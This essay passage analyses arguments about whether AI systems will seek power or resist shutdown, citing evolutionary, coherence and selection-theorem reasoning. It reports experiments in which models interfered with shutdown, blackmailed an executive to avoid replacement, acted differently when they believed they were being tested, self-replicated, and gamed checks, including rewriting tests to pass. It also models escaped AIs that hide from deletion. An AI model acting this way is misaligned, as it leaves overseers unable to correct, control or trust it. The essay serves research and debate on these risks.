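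"Most reward functions" also means most ways of shuffling rewards, not most of the AIs that people will build. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery the better choice, so half of the arrangements favour it. But Thorstad did not have a 50 per cent chance of becoming a robber, because his values came from his upbringing and his understanding of other people. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, though the theorem doesn't model training, so the evidence has to come from how training goes wrong.

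In his most damaging objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a harmless network that he calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave, but it can move around inside and do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the small example, it contains nine of the 12 states, so three-quarters of the arrangements favour going there. If we treat those nine as much the same because a sensible agent would, we can't simply count states any more, and an agent might regard the three rooms as much the same too. The count gives a useful prediction only if we already know which differences the AI cares about. A defender could fairly say that most AIs' goals concern the outside world, where a running AI can do more than one that is off. But this is a claim about AIs' goals, which the theorem was supposed to leave open.

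Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power for agents that maximise expected utility, whatever their final goals, and finds that it is a convergent goal in several senses. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they offer. For example, whether a large sum of money or control of a newspaper would give an AI more power depends on what it wants to do. The thesis predicts more when an option offers nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could achieve almost any goal. No AI has been in that situation, so researchers can check the thesis only in ordinary situations, where its predictions are weakest.

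### Does competition punish inconsistency?

Omohundro's talk also contains an argument that does rely on survival. Philosophers call it a coherence argument. Others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, and exploited agents lose resources. Competition should therefore leave agents that nobody can exploit, and these will act as if they were maximising expected utility. To maximise expected utility, an agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is, weights each number by the outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total.

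Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose an AI with these preferences has a ticket to Memphis and $100, and will pay $1 to swap its ticket for one it prefers. A trader can exploit it with a scheme called a money pump. The trader offers a Chicago ticket for the Memphis ticket and $1, then a New York ticket for the Chicago ticket and $1, then a Memphis ticket for the New York ticket and $1. The AI accepts all three offers and ends up with its original ticket and $97. After 33 rounds it has $1 left.

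The money pump shows that the AI could lose everything, but predicting that such AIs will disappear also requires a trader who finds the flaw and keeps exploiting it. Bostrom points out that agents who don't expect to meet a "savvy bookie", or who refuse to bet, lose little by being somewhat inconsistent. They may even gain, because consistency takes effort. Suppose the AI meets such a trader ten times a year and completes one cycle of trades each time, losing $30 in total. If a rival avoids this loss by spending $60 a year on checking its preferences, competition favours the inconsistent AI. Omohundro says that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. His argument that AIs will remove their other weaknesses too depends on foresight, because it assumes AIs that improve themselves and look ahead for every possible weakness.

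The loss must also affect which AIs remain. An operator who sees an AI buying the same ticket 33 times may block the trader, refund the money or correct that one mistake. None of these responses would make the AI's other preferences consistent.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in a 2025 paper and concluded that it fails. Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, had already argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. One of his counterexamples is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose it prefers a job paying $101 to the same job paying $100, but has no preference between either of these and a different job. It might swap the $101 job for the different one, then swap that for the $100 job, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down.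 An agent that follows this rule can't be exploited in this way, even though it still has gaps in its preferences.

The dispute matters for shutdown because Thornley has proposed building AIs with no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one. If the coherence argument were right, competition would tend to eliminate this lack of preference.

Even a sound coherence argument would predict very little about shutdown, because an AI can be consistent and get its highest utility from stopping promptly on request. Almost any behaviour also fits some utility function. For example, a person who keeps travelling from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back may value the travel itself.

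### What selection theorems leave out

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wants to make such arguments more rigorous. In *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021), he uses the term "selection theorem" for any result about which kinds of agent natural selection, training or the pursuit of profit would favour across a broad class of environments. These results concern an agent's basic structure, such as whether it has goals or a model of the world, and how these parts connect. He counts coherence theorems as an example, though he thinks neither their assumptions nor the structure they describe quite fits real agents.

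On Wentworth's definition, a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection". It may prove only that one strategy does at least as well as another in every case and better in some. We would then expect selection to favour the better strategy "all else equal". But all else includes whether anything produces the better strategy, what drawbacks it has, and whether success leads to more copies or influence, none of which a theorem about the best strategy can establish.

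A theorem can be very useful when the missing premises are easy to find, as a more recent result shows. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent capable of a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Before 100 pulls, researchers pick a number and let the agent choose between two goals: the door opens at most that many times, or it opens more often. If the number is 90, a competent agent will choose "at most 90", and if the number is 50, it will choose "more than 50". It switches near 70, which shows that its choices reflect the true probability.

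Richens and colleagues show that someone could recover every such probability from the agent's choices. The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. An agent that is good only at goals one step away need not have any such model. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, whose rules don't change.

The theorem covers any agent that meets this standard, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one or that it will last. Those assumptions are modest for this trait, because companies test their AIs on long and varied tasks, then keep and build on the ones that succeed. So it is reasonable to predict that the AIs they keep will have increasingly good models of the world. The coherence argument lacks similar support, because companies don't generally discard an AI for having circular preferences. A good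 model of the world would help an AI foresee a shutdown, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to prevent one.

### When means become ends

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on an online forum, goes further than Omohundro or Bostrom. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that self-preservation, resource acquisition and greater intelligence are "what agency becomes under selection". On this view, AIs that want power as a means to something else will lose to AIs that want it for its own sake. The essay argues against the picture of a superintelligent AI that fills the universe with paperclips, but it doesn't predict that the winning AIs will be kind.

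The essay's main reason is that keeping a trivial goal takes work. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that didn't have to do this work would grow faster.

This is a proper survival argument, with a trait, an advantage and a process of competition. But it gives no estimate of the advantage, which could be tiny. Suppose that AIs that value intelligence for its own sake begin as 1 per cent of the total and grow 1 per cent faster in each generation than AIs that want to make paperclips. They will need about 460 generations to become the majority, or about 46,000 if their advantage is a hundredth as large. A patient AI that wanted paperclips could also put everything into growth and make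 the paperclips later, so the two kinds might behave almost identically while the competition lasted. According to the essay, instrumental reasoning can produce much of the same behaviour, but the paperclip goal probably would not survive reflection and changes in the AI's understanding.

A commenter under the essay objected that ants do very well without being clever, and that small, simple, quickly changing AIs might likewise outcompete sophisticated ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing to control the universe. This reply makes the claim easier to defend by limiting it to AIs that compete for that kind of control, but it leaves open whether AIs will do so. The essay names lock-in as the strongest objection, since an AI with a trivial goal might win once and prevent any further competition. It also lists findings that would count against its view, such as narrow agents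 regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence, or capable models keeping their training goals as their understanding grows. The view can therefore be tested, but nobody has yet tested it on AIs that compete and improve themselves without human direction.

### Can AI have drives if it did not evolve?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun published the best-known reassuring argument of this type in *Scientific American* in 2019. They argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate, and that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI never had to do. Heylighen's argument about language models, described earlier, is similar.

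Both arguments work only if such behaviour has no other source, so Zador and LeCun would have to rule out other explanations to justify their conclusion. An AI could avoid shutdown because it reasons that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, because training rewarded habits that lead it to do so, or because it learned to from human writing, which is full of characters who fear death.

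Their claim is easier to defend if they mean only that AI lacks a built-in desire to survive for its own sake. Bostrom largely agrees. He says that an artificial agent may place no final value on its own survival but still value it as a means to other goals. The practical disagreement is about what such an agent would do. In an online debate soon after the article appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so the robot will disable it if doing so has no drawback, even though it has no survival instinct.

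LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the goal, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. A safeguard can work. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, a penalty worth more than 1 per cent of the coffee's value will stop it from disabling the switch. But if the chance rises to 60 per cent, the penalty has to be 60 times as large. And as the 32 paperclips show, it is unclear when a task is done if the agent can keep checking. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends on how well developers build the safeguards, and the fact that AI didn't evolve has no bearing on that.

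### Models that avoid shutdown in tests

Researchers can now test models for this behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, gave models a series of simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In a larger set of experiments later that year, some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs under certain instructions. These models are now old, but the more recent *SurvAIval* tests also found self-preservation in a substantial minority of episodes.

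Such results have several possible explanations, which predict different things:

| Possible explanation | What should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The AI wants to finish its task and sees shutdown as an obstacle | Another AI will finish the task |
| The AI is unsure which instruction matters more | A clear statement that shutdown comes first |
| Training gave the AI a habit of getting past obstacles | Different training, more than different reasons |
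| The AI is continuing a familiar kind of story | A less dramatic situation |

Confusion about the instructions explains much of the models' interference with shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran Palisade's first experiment and told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The interference disappeared. Palisade later found that some other models interfered even when explicitly told not to, so confusion probably isn't the whole explanation.

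A 2025 experiment by Anthropic bears more directly on instrumental reasoning. Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional business, where they learned that they were about to be replaced. Many tried to blackmail the executive responsible, and the results were similar when the models were told that the replacement would share their goals. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's account, since an AI that cared only about its goal should accept a successor equally committed to that goal. The models may have reasoned badly, doubted that the replacement would share their goals, or acted out the story that the scenario suggested. Palisade likewise found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again, which should make little difference to an AI that cares only about solving the problems it has been given.

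Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one version of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. This is a correlation, so we can't tell whether the belief changed the behaviour, but it makes a low rate of blackmail in tests less reassuring.

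None of these experiments shows whether a model has a lasting goal that shutdown would frustrate. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes means that a system needs for the end its makers gave it from behaviour that only looks instrumental because of how training, users' requests and the surroundings happened to combine. The results so far could include both kinds of behaviour.

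If models interfere with shutdown mainly because they misunderstand their instructions, the behaviour should become rarer as they get better at following instructions. But if they interfere because they can recognise that a shutdown would stop them from reaching a goal, greater ability could make the behaviour more common, or at least more skilful, unless developers also change the models' goals.

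## Will AI systems evolve to be selfish?

AIs might come to protect themselves without reasoning that shutdown would stop them from reaching a goal. Hendrycks expects natural selection to cause this, because AIs will compete and selection among competitors usually favours selfishness. This is the most fully developed survival argument about AI, and critics have answered it in detail.

### Hendrycks's premises

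The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AIs, with different goals, abilities and ways of planning.
2. Later AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already exists.
3. Some AIs will spread more than others.
4. Competition will push people to hand decisions over to AIs and to weaken the safeguards that might otherwise determine which AIs spread.
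5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the special conditions that favour altruism won't hold between AIs and people.
6. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects variety because armies, companies and private users will want different AIs. A monopoly could prevent variety, for example if a trustworthy laboratory discovered how to build human-level AI and sold it at a price that discouraged competitors, but he thinks this is very unlikely.

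Hendrycks counts the heredity condition as met if each generation of AIs resembles the last in any way. Such resemblance allows some evolution, but it isn't enough to predict that a particular trait will spread. In the earlier worked example, a trait that gave its carriers 50 per cent more copies still became rarer if fewer than about 73 per cent of those copies kept it. Companies that retrain each new model to remove unwanted habits might keep selfishness from being inherited often enough to spread.

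To support the fourth premise, Hendrycks describes a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, the staff simply ask it for a new campaign, and they may also give it access to a bank account. Competitors must do the same or fall behind. He also points to chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. This history supports the claim that developers will give up some understanding in return for performance, but it doesn't show that selection made the programs selfish.

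Hendrycks expects selfishness mainly because an AI with fewer scruples has more options. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding AI can do, and can also break the law when that is more profitable. But whether this helps it spread depends on how often people catch it. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra £1,000, and a customer who finds out cancels a contract worth £200,000. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the expected loss is £2,000 and competition favours the honest AI, but at 0.1 per cent the expected loss is only £200 and competition favours the dishonest one.

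In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from AIs that were better than us at everything and no longer needed our help.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps spread one's own information, often to the detriment of others. It doesn't require intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would therefore soon disappear. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody without a job is often selfish in this sense.

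This definition is so broad that nearly every trait selection favours counts as selfish, so the claim that selection favours selfish AIs is close to a tautology. But Hendrycks also says that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a much stronger prediction, and it requires some reason to think that AIs will spread best by working against people rather than by being useful to them.

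Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition. They call an AI selfish if its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. The two definitions classify some AIs differently:

| AI | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| A translation program that spreads because it is good and puts translators out of work | Selfish | Not selfish |
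| An agent that blocks a shutdown only in order to finish its task | Selfish, if this helps it spread | Not selfish |
| An agent that wants to keep running whatever anybody else wants | Selfish, if this helps it spread | Selfish |

The translation program could become extremely common without supporting the prediction that most people find alarming.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that breeding meets them too. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control copying, while in blind selection nobody does either. Many dog breeds became meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Those dogs had variation, heredity and differences in fitness, as lions do, but selection made them the opposite of selfish.

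Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves. But it greatly affects which traits evolve, and Hendrycks's evidence about selfishness comes from blind selection. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself.

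This is a strong objection to predicting selfishness from Lewontin's conditions alone. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show that bred AIs will be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AIs to kill. Breeders can also get results they didn't want, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

An AI that understood the criteria its designers were selecting for might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, so selection can't be what made it so. A Darwinian explanation would require AIs to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations, without designers managing to select against it. This reply is a good objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from. But if training or instrumental reasoning produced a few selfish AIs, tests could still favour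 the ones that hid their selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could well evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on those AIs' goals, which isn't obviously better for us.

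### Do customers choose safe AI?

The reassuring argument holds only if the breeders want safe AI and can recognise it. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that a competitive market can make a dangerous technology safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

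These cases do include a feedback mechanism. Companies lose customers and money after accidents, and regulators tighten the rules. But a plane crash is easy to see, people can trace it to an airline, and it kills the airline's own customers. An AI's faults may be hard to notice or may harm people other than the customer. For example, a company that buys an AI to write advertisements will notice if sales fall, but it may not notice or mind if the advertisements mislead people.

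Batu El and James Zou tested something like this in 2025 by training language models to win the approval of simulated audiences. On a simulated social media site, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. Although the audiences weren't real people, the experiment shows that selecting models for approval can make them less honest even when nobody asks for dishonesty.

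Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that powerful AIs might be indifferent to humanity. According to Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, they reply that there will be strong selection pressure to design AIs that aren't indifferent. Svarc accepts this, but points out that not being indifferent to us is very different from wanting to destroy us. If economic incentives discourage indifferent AIs, they should discourage destructive ones much more.

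Svarc is right that the selection argument doesn't support a prediction of destruction. But a strong wish to avoid destructive AIs doesn't itself provide feedback. Selection can remove a disposition only if somebody notices its effects in time. People would have to detect a destructive disposition through tests and smaller incidents, because after a large enough disaster nobody would be left to choose a safer model.

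Cappelen and colleagues didn't answer this objection in their published reply. They did suggest that AIs might face hostile conditions, with people constantly destroying them and replacing them with better models, and that this would give AIs that want power or survival more reason to fight. So destroying and replacing AIs, which breeders rely on to remove bad ones, could also give some AIs a motive to resist. That motive would come from the AIs' own goals, so it adds to the selection argument and needs separate evidence.

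### Many breeders, and cleverer animals

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, and the main disagreement is about how easily a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario.

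Müller and his co-authors think the spread of AI models is more like ecology than husbandry, because nobody controls copying centrally. Anyone can download and modify a model with published weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that breeding does not require central control, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without it. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type.

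Boudry's reply is convincing for traits on which breeders disagree, such as whether an AI should be formal or chatty, but weaker for traits that help with something nearly all breeders want. If nearly all of them prefer AIs that report success, and hiding a failure is an easy way to report success, thousands of independent breeders could all select for concealment even though none of them wants it.

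Müller and his co-authors also object that animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which didn't help cattle escape. Developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. As AIs become more intelligent, the gap that makes control possible narrows. Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess engines stronger for decades, and that the engines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

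The chess engines are a counterexample to the claim that greater ability at a task always makes a system harder to control. But they can only play chess, whereas general AI agents can read their operators' messages, write software and work out that somebody is testing them. We can't learn from chess engines whether selection for these wider abilities weakens control.

Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeders can check what they have bred. In their reply to Boudry, they argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks, there is a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that there is some risk, but points out that breeders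 chose animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a badly bred AI could do more damage than a badly bred dog before anyone notices.

### What would happen if AIs escaped?

Müller and his co-authors compare attempts to eradicate escaped AIs to the use of antibiotics, because imperfect control will select most strongly for the ability to evade it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that such AIs needn't be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

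An invented example shows how the antibiotic effect would work. Suppose 1,000 AIs have escaped. Each week, every one of them has a 60 per cent chance of making another copy, and defenders then delete half of the total. The population shrinks by a fifth each week, since 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8. But suppose that ten of the AIs have an inherited ability to hide, so that defenders delete only 30 per cent of them each week. These will grow by 12 per cent a week:

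| Weeks | Ordinary AIs | AIs that hide | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 106 | 31 | 23% |
| 20 | 11 | 96 | 89% |
| 30 | 1 | 300 | over 99% |

If none of the AIs could hide, however, the same imperfect defence would probably eliminate all of them within a year. So imperfect control can succeed if it removes AIs faster than they copy themselves and no variant escapes it, just as people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone.

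Boudry also accepts that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is only modestly reassuring, because parasites depend on their hosts and AIs may eventually not depend on us. One of Boudry's readers made a better point about the early stages. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AIs would likewise start with any docility their developers had given them, and might keep much of it until selection had time to act.

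In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could make a working copy of themselves without human help. Some of these used models small enough to run on a personal computer. That year the UK AI Security Institute also published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into smaller tasks such as getting computing power, copying weights and staying in operation. The best model then available succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

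These results are a lower limit for late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since. In the hacking research that Müller and colleagues cite, models have already copied themselves to other machines without permission. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, for example through altered instructions or further training.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

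Part of the dispute is about words. Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. Boudry thinks this is like saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into finding poodles cute. Both sides agree about what happened to the beet and the poodle, so no experiment could settle this part of the dispute.

They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which they interpret as requiring us to base decisions on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the same principle led countries to reject nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which did great harm. The disagreement is mainly about values, and it may be narrow in practice, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

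Other parts of the dispute are factual:

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| AIs are close to evolving outside human control | How many unauthorised copies exist, how long they last and how much they differ |
| Selection for intelligence weakens control | Whether overseers catch less bad behaviour as models become more capable |
| Users undo the docility that companies select for | How downloaded models change as people modify and share them |
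| Many breeders prevent convergence | Which traits nearly all breeders favour, deliberately or not |

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) similarly ask for the distinction between breeding and ecosystems to be turned into measurable thresholds. They find the distinction useful, but say that regulators can't act on it until then.

### Experiments with generations of agents

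Researchers have begun to run small versions of these processes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent began with ten units of a resource. In every round, an agent could give some to a partner, who received twice the amount given. If an agent with ten units gave five to a partner with ten, the partner would have 20 and the donor five. Giving therefore raised the group's total but left the donor with less.

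After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations. No agent met the same partner twice, so it couldn't expect a favour back from the agent it had helped. But donors could see how their partners had treated others.

Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended on the model. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish those who didn't give. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and those based on GPT-4o became more distrustful over the generations. A simple survival argument would predict that all of them became selfish, because giving lowers an agent's rank unless others reward it. The selection rule was the same in every case, so the differences between models must have come from the starting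 models themselves. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now old, and agents that cooperate with one another won't necessarily cooperate with people.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that new agents in the donor game might have become more cooperative because of how language models rewrite strategies, rather than because of selection. Their own experiment included a control for this.

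The researchers simulated two markets, each with 20 agents and 25 rounds, and ran each market ten times. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 more every round for answering an arithmetic question about five-digit numbers. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or piece of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was an altered version of a successful agent's. Nobody told the agents the rules, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

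In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and picked the parents of new agents at random too. The results were as follows:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control without selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

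Selection was severe. In either market, an average early agent lost a little over 200 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

Accuracy seems to have risen in the control without any selection, perhaps because the model tends to write fuller instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt, though with only ten runs the rise could also have been due to chance. Someone who saw only the first market might have credited selection with the whole increase from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, selection more than offset any tendency for accuracy to rise without it.

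The fall in accuracy is the finding that matters most to the dispute about breeding. People designed the market, and it didn't reward wrong answers. But agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selecting for cheap answers also produced inaccurate ones. A breeder who knew about this link could have predicted the result. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a well-known link and warn that others may be harder to foresee. The agents became careless rather than selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and a real customer would soon have noticed that nine answers in ten were wrong.

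The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mixes human and automatic selection in a different way. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one to rewrite its own code and tests the result. Over repeated rounds, the best agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Müller and his co-authors see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that decide which agents have offspring.

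Boudry is right that people set the criteria, but agents can meet them in ways people didn't intend. When Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they avoided falsely claiming to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed such claims. An automated selection process would have kept that agent and built on it.

### Could cheating spread by example?

A trait can also spread between AIs without anybody copying an AI. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of heredity, and in the donor game new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Cheating might spread similarly. If several agents share a coding job and one finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work, teammates that can see this may start to do the same.

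Whether this would be selection depends on why the teammates copied the cheat. If they copied it because it succeeded, cheats that an overseer rejected should spread much less than accepted ones. If seeing the cheat were enough to make them copy it, rejected cheats would spread almost as well, and the process would be more like an infection than selection for success. In the Price equation, this spread would belong mostly in the transmission term.

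Rejecting cheats should help stop the cheating if agents copy what succeeds, but if they copy whatever they see, it would be better to keep them from seeing one another's cheating. If agents started each job with no record of earlier ones, cheating would have to begin again every time. It could persist for much longer if they shared notes or if a company trained its next model on their work.

### The return of GPT-4o

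Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a gene benefits from successful deception by becoming more common, but a deployed language model doesn't, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But the history of OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests that a deployed model's behaviour can affect its future, at least for a while.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could keep using the old model, and OpenAI restored it within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

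A survival argument might say that GPT-4o lasted because its warm manner made people attached to it. We can test this against Elster's conditions. Let X be the warmth, Y the attachment and Z the users:

1. **The attachment was an effect of the warmth.** This is likely, since many users said so, but people had also grown used to the model and built their work around it.
2. **The attachment was good for the users.** This is doubtful. Some people found the model comforting, but families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on its conversations with vulnerable users. For a survival argument it only matters that the attachment helped the model to last.
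3. **OpenAI did not intend it.** This is partly true. OpenAI wanted a pleasant model, but evidently didn't plan for one that it would struggle to withdraw.
4. **The users did not recognise it.** This is false. They knew what they liked and demanded it back.
5. **The attachment maintained the warmth through the users.** This is true for about six months, because the protests led OpenAI to restore the model.

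The users acted deliberately, so this isn't a functional explanation in Elster's strict sense. It is closer to what Cohen called a purposive elaboration. But the feedback step is unusually well documented. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their projects and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Warmth was therefore one cause of the model's survival, but we can't tell whether the protests would have succeeded if subscribers hadn't also complained about needing more time.

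The feedback was too weak to save the model for good. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the attachment, because people who didn't pay hadn't been able to choose the model since August. If one user in 20 paid, the share among those who had the choice would be about 2 per cent. That is still a small minority, and keeping an old model in service costs money.

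GPT-4o's warmth outlasted the model itself. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier about a week after the protests, described GPT-5.1 in November 2025 as warmer by default, and later said that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI chose to reproduce the trait, and could choose which parts of it to keep. It said that it wanted GPT-5 to be warmer without flattering users more. It is an open question whether a company can select for warmth without also producing the user attachment that made GPT-4o so hard to withdraw, or whether the two are as closely linked as tokens and accuracy were in Pilgrim's market.

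## What training selects for

With GPT-4o, the feedback depended on protests and a company's decisions, so nobody could say exactly how strong it was. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is part of the software, because each score changes the weights and therefore how the model acts next time. This meets Elster's demand for a mechanism better than anything in the history of institutions. But the algorithm responds only to what a model does, and many cognitive patterns can produce the same behaviour.

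### One update in numbers

Suppose a coding model has to repair a program that fails its tests. It can try to fix the program, or it can cheat by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. At first it cheats in 10 per cent of attempts. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Honest attempts succeed half the time, so the average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make an action more likely if it earned more than average and less likely if it earned less. Let p be the chance of cheating, and suppose that a single number in the model, θ, sets this chance, with θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). When the model cheats, the update is:

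change in θ = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1, this comes to 0.45 × 0.9, or 0.405. θ rises from −2.197 to −1.792, and the chance of cheating rises from 10 to 14.3 per cent. After an honest attempt, the last factor is −p instead of 1 − p. The chance of cheating therefore falls from 10 to 9.6 per cent after an honest success and rises from 10 to 10.5 per cent after an honest failure.

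A real model has billions of weights. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each one would affect the probability of what the model wrote, then adjusts them all at once. Simple versions give equal credit to everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing.

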